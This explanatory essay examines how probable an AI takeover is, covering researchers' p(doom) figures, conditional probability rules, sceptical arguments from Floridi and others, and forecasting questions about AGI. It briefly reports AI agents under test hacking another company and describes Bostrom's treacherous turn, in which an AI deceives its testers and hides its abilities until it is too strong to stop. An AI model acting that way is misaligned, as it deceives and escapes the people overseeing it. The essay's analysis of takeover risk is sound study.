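# How probable is an AI takeover? Sceptical probability arguments and claims of the form "if AGI exists, then"

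## The disputed claim and the probability rules it needs

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Some of the researchers who build advanced AI think this could happen within years. Sceptics think it is improbable, some because it would need many conditions to hold at once, some because nothing like it has ever happened, and some because the kind of AI that could do it may never exist. Those who worry about a takeover often make a conditional claim, such as "if someone builds AGI, then a takeover is likely". A common reply is that such a claim carries little information until somebody shows that AGI is likely too.

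Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a forecast of it is only as clear as the definition it uses. Superintelligence is AI that is smarter than the best human minds. Extinction is the death of every human. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, whatever the cause.

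These events overlap but are not the same. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, describes a takeover in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). In his description, AI systems pursuing goals run affairs on Earth the way humans do now, and even a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die in a takeover, but he counts it as the end of human self-determination even if nobody does. So a takeover can happen without extinction. AI could also contribute to extinction without a takeover, for instance if terrorists used it to design a pathogen. A human dictatorship that used AI to hold power forever would be an existential catastrophe without extinction or an AI takeover. On these definitions, a takeover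 is always an existential catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than an existential catastrophe from AI. Either takeover or extinction could be the more probable, because each can happen without the other.

### From Good's remark to p(doom)

The worry about an AI takeover is much older than today's AI systems. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention humans need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher Luciano Floridi quoted this passage in a 2016 essay, *Should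 we be afraid of AI?*, alongside the public warnings that had revived it. Stephen Hawking had said in 2014 that full AI could end the human race, Bill Gates had said in 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence, and Elon Musk had compared AI development to "summoning the demon". Floridi called true AI "utterly implausible" and offered Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of the real state of the art. Microsoft had pulled Tay from Twitter after 16 hours because it had picked up its users' abuse.

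Ten years later the argument returned to the news, this time over probability estimates. People in the field use "p(doom)" for a person's stated probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, often without a definition or deadline. On September 8, 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him and gave his own estimate. The posts came weeks after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. They also came weeks before Anthropic's expected stock-market listing, so some readers suspected they were marketing. In October Geoffrey Irving, a former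 chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. By then commentators were also asking what such figures measure, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, dismissed them as hunches.

### Event, deadline and condition

Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found early in his work that expert predictions were often too vague to check. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes Tetlock's remedy, which was to tie each forecast to something objective and set a deadline. A forecast about AI takeover also needs a stated condition, meaning whatever the forecaster assumes. Hubinger's statement is a useful example because readers misinterpreted it within days.

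According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger said that AI "could kill all humans" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". His figure is for extinction, though it is easy to misread as the probability of an AI takeover. GDN Online noted that he did not spell out how AI would cause extinction, so the figure may include deaths that involve no takeover, and it excludes any takeover that people survive. The death of all humans is at least a definite event. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, used a vaguer description the same night, "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked which outcomes are similarly bad.

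Some news reports got the deadline wrong. Hubinger's decade runs from September 2026 to September 2036, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* correctly gave it as the next 10 years. But The Irish Times reported a chance of more than 10% that AI kills everyone by 2030, and credited the forecast to a "whistleblower". Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later restated his figure as applying "by 2030". These reports most likely conflated two posts. Coxon had written, without giving a number, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed his post directly above Hubinger's. The headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, attributed the date to Coxon alone and gave no percentage, which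 is close to what he wrote.

If the danger were the same every year, the slip would more than double the claimed probability. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, or roughly 4.4% by the end of 2030, whereas a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the full decade. Hubinger didn't claim that the danger is constant, and if it grows with the technology, it would fall mostly in the later years. The only certain conclusion from his own words is that his probability for 2030 can't exceed his probability for 2036, since anything that happens by the earlier date has also happened by the later one.

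Changing only the deadline can change a forecast a lot. Harford reports on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems do the forecasting. Their forecasts for the chance of AI killing around a billion people are under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

The condition is the part of a claim that people state least often. Hubinger later said that the risk from present models is low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted. According to Gaydio, he worries about superintelligence that arises when AI builds smarter versions of itself. But he gave an unconditional probability for the decade, so it presumably already reflects his doubts about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2036.

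Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies "because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems", but it is unclear whether he means 50% if someone develops such systems or 50% overall. A reader who thinks their development is 60% likely would get a 30% overall chance that everyone dies this way from the first reading, and 50% from the second. Irving gives no date for the deaths, only a window of two to ten years in which human actions will settle the outcome, and he says the figure isn't precise. Christiano's estimate is explicitly conditional. He puts the chance of takeover at something like a coin flip if developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way. He doesn't expect them to do that, so he hopes the real probability is much lower, and he describes it only as "exceptionally high".

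| Who | Event | Deadline | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | none stated | over 10% |
| Coxon | AI kills all humans | end of the decade | none stated | none ("could") |
| Irving | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | none | unclear | about 50% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | none for this figure | AI built in the fastest, easiest way | about a coin flip |
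| AI forecasters in Harford | AI kills about a billion people | 2030; 2050 | none stated | under 0.5%; under 5% |

The figure in each row is an answer to a different question, though newspapers can present them all as competing answers to the same one. One person could hold both Irving's 50% and Hubinger's "over 10%" at the same time without contradiction.

### Three rules of probability

Following the rest of the dispute takes a little arithmetic, which an example about a late bus can show. Over 100 working mornings, it rains on 30, and the bus is late on 15 of those 30. The bus is also late on 7 of the 70 dry mornings.

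The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. To find it, look only at the cases where A holds and ask in what share of them B holds too:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), as long as P(A) is above zero.

Here P(late | rain), the probability that the bus is late on a rainy morning, is 15 out of 30, or 50%. You can't use it to work out how often rain falls, because it could also be 50% in a desert town where it rains once a year. Swapping "late" and "rain" gives a different probability. The bus is late on 22 mornings, and 15 of those are wet, so P(rain | late) is about 68%.

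The chain rule turns the definition round to give the probability that several things all happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C | A and B)

Rain and a late bus together have a probability of 30% × 50% = 15%. If a passenger misses a connecting train on 40% of the mornings when it rains and the bus is late, all three happen together on 6% of mornings. Each new factor is the probability of an event given that all the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the chance of rain by the overall chance of a late bus would instead give 30% × 22% = 6.6%, less than half the correct 15%. This mistake is easy to spot with two factors, but it may not be in a chain of ten, where it compounds.

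The law of total probability adds up the different ways in which a thing can happen:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

For the bus, this is 30% × 50% plus 70% × 10%, or 22%, which matches a direct count of late mornings. A passenger who considered only rainy mornings would get 15%.

### The two factors

Put AGI in the place of rain and takeover in the place of the late bus, and fix a date, say 2036:

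P(takeover by 2036) = P(AGI by 2036) × P(takeover by 2036 | AGI by 2036) + P(no AGI by 2036) × P(takeover by 2036 | no AGI by 2036)

The probability of a takeover by a given date is the probability of AGI by that date times the probability of a takeover by that date given AGI, plus any chance of a takeover by that date without AGI.

That last term is easy to leave out, and its importance depends on the definition of AGI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026, in a passage that CBS News quoted, that an AI need not match every human ability to become very dangerous, only surpass enough of them. A system that was superhuman at hacking and persuasion but poor at much ordinary office work might fail a strict test for AGI. If it then seized control, that takeover would count towards the last term. A stricter definition makes AGI less likely by any given date and moves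 more of the takeover risk into that term.

The second factor also needs the right date. "AGI would eventually lead to a takeover" is a weaker claim than "AGI by 2036 would lead to a takeover by 2036", because AGI might arrive in 2035 and leave little time. If someone gives AGI by 2036 a probability of 50%, and a takeover at any later time a probability of 40% given AGI, the product of 20% includes takeovers after 2036, so it overstates the probability of a takeover by 2036.

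A sceptic can dispute either factor. If the probability of AGI is 50% and the probability of takeover given AGI is 20%, figures chosen only for illustration, then the probability of takeover is 10%, ignoring takeovers without AGI. A sceptic who believes AGI is far off might lower the first factor to 5% and accept the second, which gives 1%. Another might expect AGI soon but trust developers to keep control of it, and so accept the first factor but lower the second to 2%, which also gives 1%. A run of startling advances in AI should make the first sceptic raise their estimate considerably. The second already expected such advances and would want to see how the systems behave. Floridi was disputing the first factor when he wrote "utterly implausible".

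People who worry about extinction can have the same disagreement even when they give the same overall probability. If all the risk in Hubinger's 10% estimate comes from superintelligence, then someone who accepts the estimate and gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 must put the chance of extinction by that date, given superintelligence, at 20%. Someone who accepts it but gives superintelligence only a 12% chance must put that conditional probability at about 83%. Anyone who puts the chance of superintelligence by 2036 below 10% must reject the estimate, however deadly they think superintelligence would be.

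## What a sentence of the form "if AGI exists, then" asserts

A warning such as "if someone builds AGI, then a takeover is likely" is about the probability of a takeover given AGI, not the probability that AGI will be built. Logicians call the "if" part the antecedent and the "then" part the consequent. Sceptics complain that the warning is not very informative without a probability for the antecedent. People who give such warnings answer that a conditional can be worth knowing even when nobody can say how likely its antecedent is.

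### The Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse

Luciano Floridi made the complaint in 2015, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*. His "Singularitarians" believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it could well dominate humanity, and that people alive today have a duty to prevent this. He noted that they sometimes state their view conditionally, which he called "shrewd" because it is correct that we would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared. But he added that we would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, bringing war, famine and death as in the Book of Revelation. The comparison suggests that such a conditional can be true without giving anyone a reason to prepare for the event it describes.

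His argument runs roughly like this:

1. If a superintelligence appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble.
2. If the Four Horsemen appeared, humanity would be in even deeper trouble.
3. Nobody has reason to worry about the Horsemen, because nobody has reason to expect them.
4. So a true "if ... then" sentence gives no reason to worry unless there is also reason to expect what comes after the "if".
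5. A superintelligence is logically possible, meaning that the idea contains no contradiction. But the same goes for the Horsemen, so this is no reason to expect one.
6. Nobody knows how to begin engineering true AI, so a superintelligence is "utterly implausible", a phrase he used again in *Should we be afraid of AI?*
7. So nobody has reason to worry about a superintelligence.

Most of this is hard to fault. Logical possibility is a very weak standard. In Floridi's example, it is logically possible that an unknown relative has just died and left you $10 million, but you still shouldn't spend the money. But the Horsemen example shows only that some conditionals of this form are idle. To show that the one about superintelligence is idle too, Floridi needs its antecedent to be about as improbable as the one about the Horsemen, or at least too improbable to be worth preparing for, and only step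 6 supports that.

Suppose, for illustration, that the arrival of either the Horsemen or a superintelligence would bring disaster with a probability of 90%. If the Horsemen have a one in a billion chance of arriving this century, the chance of a disaster from them is slightly under one in a billion. If a superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving, the chance of a disaster from it is 4.5%, which is 50 million times higher. Both "if" sentences have the same form and the same 90%, so their form can't explain why one of them is silly.

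It would also not be enough for Floridi to show that superintelligence is unlikely. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal philosopher John Danaher says that nobody needs to take an infinitesimal probability of existential catastrophe seriously, but that a risk of 5% or 10% may be high enough to matter, given the stakes.

Floridi's main reason in 2015 was that we have no idea how to start building true AI, partly because we understand so little about our own brains. He also warned against relying on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He repeated The Economist's joke that turkeys, which had more than doubled in weight since 1929, would be as big as humans in 150 years. Growth that looks exponential often flattens into an S-shaped curve. His warning about extrapolation is fair, but it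 doesn't establish where AI progress will flatten, which could be well above human ability.

A year later Floridi (2016), in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, repeated the comparison with the Horsemen and called anxieties about superintelligent machines "scientifically unjustified". His example came from the Loebner Prize, a contest in which programs try to pass for human. A judge told a program that a car couldn't fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program replied that it wasn't a walking encyclopaedia, and still won the consolation prize. In 2015 Floridi had bet that no program would win the contest's gold medal by July 2018, and none did. But ordinary chatbots now answer questions like the one about the car correctly. Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*,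 called the Turing test a way to check whether AI is getting any closer, though he insisted that passing it wouldn't prove intelligence. If the early failures were evidence for his view, the progress since then is evidence against it.

Floridi also denies something the takeover argument doesn't need. By "true AI" he means a machine that really thinks. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a notice for one of his lectures, describes today's AI in his terms, as systems that act effectively, solve problems and shape outcomes without any understanding. But AGI, as defined earlier, is about performance at cognitive work, and a takeover is about control. Neither definition mentions understanding. Floridi says that machines "no cleverer than a toaster" already outperform us at more and more tasks. His case against thinking machines therefore doesn't show that unthinking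 ones won't outperform us at most tasks, or that they could never act against us. He thinks the serious danger is that people will misuse the technology, but that is a separate claim that needs its own defence.

The 2022 article adds Bertrand Russell's teapot. Nobody can disprove that a china teapot orbits the sun between Earth and Mars, but this is no reason to believe in it. The comparison is imperfect because large companies are trying to build AGI, while none are trying to put a teapot in orbit. Floridi says he would change his mind if there were evidence that something in our present or foreseeable understanding of computer science makes superintelligence even remotely plausible. He also rejects the milder view that superintelligence is just a long way off. He writes that if a machine like the Terminator were only "not yet" possible, we should panic immediately.

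He has granted that superintelligence would mean deep trouble, and in 2022 he insisted on "would" where Hawking had said "could". The rest of his argument therefore offers no reassurance to anyone who accepts this and comes to think that superintelligence has a real chance of arriving. In surveys, AI researchers already give human-level AI a far higher chance than one would give the Horsemen.

Floridi's argument needs the antecedent to be implausible, and some of his critics missed this weak point. The Next Web's *Just because robots can’t enslave us today doesn’t mean A.I. will be* (2016) replied that something that hasn't happened yet can still happen. That's true, but Floridi had already granted the possibility, and the reply would work equally well for the Horsemen. A colleague later made a similar argument, that people had once thought flying impossible and so might be wrong about AI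 too. Floridi answered that the same reasoning would support human immortality. The Next Web had a better point about his claim that there had been no progress, which is relevant to how plausible the antecedent is. The program he mocked had scored 107 out of 120 for the relevance, correctness and clarity of its answers.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) is a more recent attempt to test the case for existential risk, using the record of 2023 to 2025. It separates observable risks, such as lost jobs and concentrated power, from the speculative risk of superintelligence with the wrong goals. It also objects that the intelligence explosion has gone sixty years without empirical validation. Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine in those years, which is some evidence that one is hard to build. But those years can't test whether an explosion would follow from building one, because only cases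 in which such a machine exists could do that.

### Three readings of "if"

Floridi was careful to say that the conditional he granted is true in more than the sense of *ex falso quodlibet*, the principle that anything follows from a falsehood. Reading "if" in that sense would have made his concession worthless.

One reading treats "if A then B" as a material conditional, the version in logic textbooks. It is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Let A be AGI by some date and B a takeover by that date, with P(A) = 0.1 and P(B|A) = 0.2. The conditional is false only if AGI arrives and no takeover follows, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. It is therefore true with probability 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, even though a takeover is unlikely given AGI. Of those 92 percentage points, 90 come from futures in which AGI doesn't arrive by that date.

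The opposite conditional, "if AGI, then no takeover", does even better, at 98%. Both become more probable as AGI becomes less probable:

| | AGI has a 10% chance | AGI has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AGI and a takeover both happen | 2% | 0.2% |
| Material conditional "if AGI, then takeover" | 92% | 99.2% |
| Material conditional "if AGI, then no takeover" | 98% | 99.8% |
| Probability of a takeover given AGI | 20% | 20% |

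Someone certain that AGI will never exist would have to be certain of both material conditionals. Nobody who warns about AGI means a material conditional, so a sceptic who calls the warning "trivially true" has misunderstood it.

People normally use "if" to make an ordinary indicative conditional, such as "if you strike that match, it will light". The speaker claims a connection between the two halves and takes some background for granted, such as that the match is dry. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that we judge such a sentence by hypothetically adding the antecedent to what we already believe and seeing whether we then expect the consequent. When the antecedent is "AGI exists", we therefore set aside futures without AGI. This makes the ordinary conditional look like a statement of conditional probability, but the two don't correspond exactly. David Lewis proved in 1976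 that, outside trivial cases, no proposition can have a probability that always equals P(B|A), the probability of the consequent given the antecedent. Philosophers still disagree about what makes an ordinary conditional true.

Arguments about AI are usually clearest when they state a high conditional probability outright, for example "given AGI, the probability of a takeover is at least 80%". Such a claim gives a number and allows for exceptions. It is false if the probability of a takeover given AGI is only 20%, however probable AGI itself is. The ordinary conditional "if AGI, then takeover" would also be a poor summary of that 20% estimate, because anyone who accepts the estimate and supposes that AGI exists should expect no takeover.

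The verb in the second half of such a sentence matters as much as the "if". Hawking's remark that full AI "could" end the human race would be true even if the probability of that outcome, given full AI, were 1%. Floridi's "would" commits him to a much higher probability.

### When a supposed future makes present demands

A writer can also start from an "if" and gradually forget it. In *If and Then*, Alfred Nordmann (2007) found this habit among ethicists writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement. His "if-and-then statement" begins with a technology that might one day exist and ends with a consequence that needs attention now. The reader ends up taking for granted a future that looked improbable at the start.

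Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. He accepts that if we could conquer ageing, we would face the question of whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. This turns a question for a future society into an accusation against people living now, though nobody has shown that the research will work. Nordmann thinks this wastes ethical concern, which he considers scarce, on implausible futures and leaves too little for present developments. He also complains that writers fail to distinguish what the laws of nature allow from what humans can build.

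An argument about AI can go wrong in the same way. Someone might argue that superintelligence might exist, and that if it did, it could destroy humanity, so preventing this must take priority over the harms AI does today. The conclusion needs a further premise about how likely or how near superintelligence is, and about what prevention would require us to give up.

Nordmann contrasts his examples with a warning he doesn't object to, that if current warming trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. People responded to that claim by asking whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them. Those questions are about past and present conditions, which determine whether the antecedent comes true. By this standard, writers on AGI avoid foreshortening if they examine what present systems can do, how fast they are improving and who is building the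 next ones, instead of going straight from "superintelligence is possible" to a list of duties.

The critique started an argument about how much speculation ethics should allow. Armin Grunwald quotes a blunt version of the charge, that ethicists were busy with thought-reading devices and neglected incremental developments that mattered more. He observes that if this is right, large parts of the ethics of nanotechnology are misguided. Diane Michelfelder's *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines* (2011) defends speculative thinking, especially about computing, on the grounds that it can bring out values people would otherwise overlook, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and raise questions nobody would otherwise ask. These are good reasons to think about improbable cases, but they don't make the cases more probable, so they don't answer the complaint about foreshortening.

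A stronger reply appeals to the size of the stakes. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for an unlikely event if it would be bad enough, which is why people insure their houses against fire. Attention may be scarce, but how much a possibility deserves depends on its severity as well as its likelihood. Ethicists who wait until a technology is likely may also find that others have already made the important decisions.

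Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied Nordmann's critique to AI in *AI going rogue?*, a review of peer-reviewed papers about existential risk. They wanted to know which unstated assumptions make a future with uncontrollable AI seem plausible. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries, of which 81 remained after they removed duplicates and papers that didn't fit their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each remaining paper.

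Bareis and colleagues describe calculations of probabilities, thresholds and dates as "very widespread" in these papers, but don't give a count. For example, Turchin estimated a 5% probability of AGI within the next few years and assumed that human-level AI would pose an existential risk as soon as anyone created it. Dung argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Several papers cited a survey in which experts on average gave a 50% probability of human-level AI by 2061. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures make speculation seem precise, make their authors look like experts on the future, and imply that somebody must act.

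The reviewers also criticised how the papers handle plausibility. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on. Thorstad was an exception, arguing that an intelligence explosion would run into physical limits and shortages of resources. Definitions of AGI were vague, and many papers linked a loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy. They often assumed that machines would acquire mental states, without showing how. The reviewers conclude that the futures in this literature are "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise.

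That conclusion goes further than their evidence. The review shows that many authors left out the present conditions that determine whether the antecedent comes true. But it doesn't measure those conditions either, so it can't show that AGI is improbable, and a badly defended claim may still be true. The reviewers also admit that their databases miss some views in the field, and they cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate.

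It is also a bit unfair to ask people to show that AGI is likely and then fault them for offering a probability. Turchin at least separates the two factors, so a reader can reject his 5%, or his assumption about human-level AI, and see what changes. But the assumption that "AGI would pose an existential risk" is weaker than it sounds, because it gives no probability of a catastrophe and could be true even if the risk were small.

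### What counts as possible for a superintelligence

Floridi objected to a loose "could" in the antecedent, and Danaher found a similar looseness in the consequent. Danaher was discussing *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could easily drive humanity to extinction. Bostrom says that an AI with hostile goals might realise that people were testing it, behave well until it was too strong to stop, and then act on its goals. He calls this the treacherous turn. If it's a real possibility, good behaviour in a closed test environment doesn't prove that an AI is safe to release.

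Danaher compares this to an argument about God. Some philosophers say that pointless suffering is evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists answer that human minds are too limited to tell whether any suffering is pointless, because God may have reasons beyond our understanding. In both arguments, people appeal to a mind far greater than ours to block an inference from how things seem to how they are. It is hard to know where to stop reasoning this way. Bostrom also allows that an AI might hide its abilities, and Danaher points out that a dangerous AI could then exist already. Perhaps Google's self-driving car, or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, was hiding its abilities until it had a chance to use them.

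A reader can treat this result as absurd and conclude that the debate has been using what Danaher calls an "absurdly low modal standard", meaning that it takes far too little for something to count as possible. Cautious testing then becomes informative again. Or the reader can agree that we have no idea what a superintelligence might do, in which case Bostrom should be more worried than he is, and we should shut down AI research and hope we aren't too late. Danaher leaves the choice open, and he says legitimate concerns about AI risk can survive his criticism.

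His point matters for any conditional about AGI. Once someone supposes a superintelligence, almost any feat can seem possible for it, and it is easy to write a consequent that no test could count against. But P(takeover | AGI) depends on how likely such feats are. We can learn little about that probability from the bare possibility that an AI might deceive its testers, and more from experiments on how often AI systems do so and under what conditions.

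### Conditionals that are useful without a forecast

Conditionals can also make an argument easier to inspect. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues for three premises: there will be human-level AI before long; if there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI smarter than any human; and if there is AI smarter than any human, there will soon be AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

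Chalmers's opening premise asserts the antecedent of the next one, and he defends it separately, so he doesn't foreshorten anything. One of his reasons is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human engineers should be able to produce it too. But the clause about defeaters means that if such AI never appears, a defender can always say that some defeater intervened. The conclusion also becomes a forecast only when someone estimates how likely defeaters are. A reader who gives vastly superhuman AI a 60% probability if there are no defeaters, and thinks there is a 70% chance that there won't be any, gets 42% by this route. The argument doesn't address whether that AI would take over.

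Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used a conditional as the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. They mean that the probability of everyone dying, given that someone builds it, is close to 1. They can't intend the material reading, because then anyone who was sure that nobody will ever build one would have to agree with the title. The title doesn't forecast that anyone will build one, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make sure that nobody does.

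A warning label on a bottle of poison works the same way. "If you drink this, you will die" is useful to you however unlikely you are to drink it. So the claim that a conditional is uninformative until someone shows its antecedent to be likely is only partly right. It holds for someone predicting whether a takeover will happen, who needs both the probability of AGI and the probability of a takeover given AGI. But someone deciding whether to build AGI, or to let others build it, needs to know what would follow if they did, and their decision helps determine whether the antecedent comes true. This differs from a conditional about the Four Horsemen, whom nobody can decide to summon. Christiano's coin flip is also conditional on a decision, since developers can choose not to build AI in the fastest and easiest way.

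The antecedent still matters to such a decision because prevention takes effort. A government that enforced a ban on superintelligence would waste that effort if nobody could build it anyway. And a conditional isn't true just because it would be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that death would follow with a probability close to 1, which requires a strong argument.

The second half of an if-then commitment is a promise rather than a prediction. In the pattern Holden Karnofsky described in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a developer promises that if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will have certain protections in place, and will delay the model if they aren't ready. In one of his examples, the ability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the protection is ensuring that customers can't easily get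 such help from the model.

A developer can make this promise without saying how probable the dangerous ability is. One who thinks the ability will never appear can make the same promise as one who expects it next year, and gives up little beyond the cost of testing. The most expensive demands also apply only once the antecedent is true, which avoids the problem Nordmann described. But the commitment works only if the tests detect the ability, and a developer who made the promise voluntarily can withdraw it. Developers also still need some forecasts. If the protections take two years to build, someone has to start work before the tests find anything, and whether that is worth the money depends on how likely the ability is to appear and how soon.

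## What changes when a forecast assumes AGI

Ramsey proposed judging an "if" sentence by adding the antecedent to what you already believe and seeing what you then expect. AGI's arrival by a particular date would be evidence about how developers built it, who they were and what rules they worked under, so a forecaster who assumes it has to revise those beliefs too, rather than just add AGI to today's world.

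### What else would probably be true

An assumption about when AGI arrives changes what we should expect about how it was built, who built it and how long people had to prepare. If someone builds AGI by 2030, they probably used methods much like today's and work for one of the companies now in the lead. Most of the laws that apply would already exist, and researchers would have had only a few years to learn how to control such a system. If AGI first arrives in 2085, today's methods probably weren't enough. The builder could be an organisation that doesn't exist yet, and there would have been decades for safety research and lawmaking.

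A forecaster can't estimate the danger of AGI under today's conditions and apply that estimate to AGI built at any date. Someone who thinks AGI built with today's methods would be uncontrollable, but expects those methods to fail to produce it, could without contradiction give a low probability of takeover given AGI.

Later arrival isn't automatically safer, though. In *Forecasting thread*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (posting as elifland, 2022) thought a delay would probably help by leaving more time for technical work, but perhaps not much if the most useful systems to study appear only near the end. He was unsure whether delay would help or hurt cooperation between developers, because the leaders in a later race might not care about safety at all.

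### Averaging over arrival dates

If the risk depends on when AGI arrives, then P(takeover | AGI) is an average over the possible dates. Here is an example with invented figures. Call AGI early if it arrives before 2040 and late if it arrives between 2040 and 2100. Suppose early AGI would lead to a takeover with a probability of 15%, and late AGI with a probability of 5%. Suppose also that, if AGI arrives this century, there is a 30% chance that it comes early and a 70% chance that it comes late. Then:

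P(takeover | AGI) = 30% × 15% + 70% × 5% = 4.5% + 3.5% = 8%

If AGI has a 60% chance of arriving this century, the unconditional probability is 60% × 8% = 4.8%, ignoring takeovers without AGI.

Now suppose fast progress leads the forecaster to swap the weights, so that AGI is 70% likely to come early if it comes at all. P(takeover | AGI) rises to 12%, although the forecaster still thinks early and late AGI are each as dangerous as before. The deadline in the condition matters for the same reason. With the original weights, this forecaster would put the probability of takeover at 15% given AGI by 2040 and 8% given AGI by 2100.

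Lifland did the same calculation with his real estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI:

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
| before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| after 2060 | 38% | 45% |

The weighted average is just over 50%, or about 56% if only the periods before 2040 are counted. His weights add up to 100%, so they assign no probability to a future in which AGI never arrives, unless he included it in the last row.

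### How real questions word the condition

Two essay contests have offered prizes for conditional forecasts of this kind. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its mind about AI. FTX went bankrupt before the contest ended, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2023), since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller successor with $225,000 in prizes. The forecasting website Metaculus has also published conditional questions, including *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (Metaculus, 2022) and *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), which is part of the series *Five Years After AGI* (Metaculus, 2024).

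| Question | What the forecaster supposes | What the forecaster predicts | Deadline for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund | AGI by 2070 | humanity will "go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential" through loss of control of AGI | none stated |
| Open Philanthropy | AGI by 2070 | "an existential catastrophe due to loss of control over an AGI system" | none stated |
| Metaculus, arrival time | AGI in one of five periods between 2022 and 2099 | the level of existential risk from AGI | question closes in 2125 |
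| will_aldred | AGI | human extinction, with no cause named | five years after AGI |
| Metaculus, default for the series | AGI, and that AGI doesn't cause extinction | various features of the world | five years after AGI |

The contests asked almost identical questions but defined AGI differently. Open Philanthropy meant something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. A system could meet that definition while still in a laboratory. The Future Fund asked entrants to imagine a world in which a computer program could do any person's job for $25 an hour or less. It counted AGI as developed once AI had transformed the world about as much as such a program would.

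The Future Fund added that human extinction, or a drastic limit on humanity's potential, "automatically counts" as such a transformation. The condition therefore includes some of the catastrophes whose probability is being estimated. In an example with 100 equally likely futures, AI can do every job in 50 of them, and five of those end in a catastrophe, so the risk given AGI is 10%. In two others, a narrower system that is superhuman at hacking causes a catastrophe before AI can do most jobs. The Future Fund's rule counts these two as futures with AGI, which raises the risk given AGI to 7 in 52, or about 13%, even though the futures themselves are the same.

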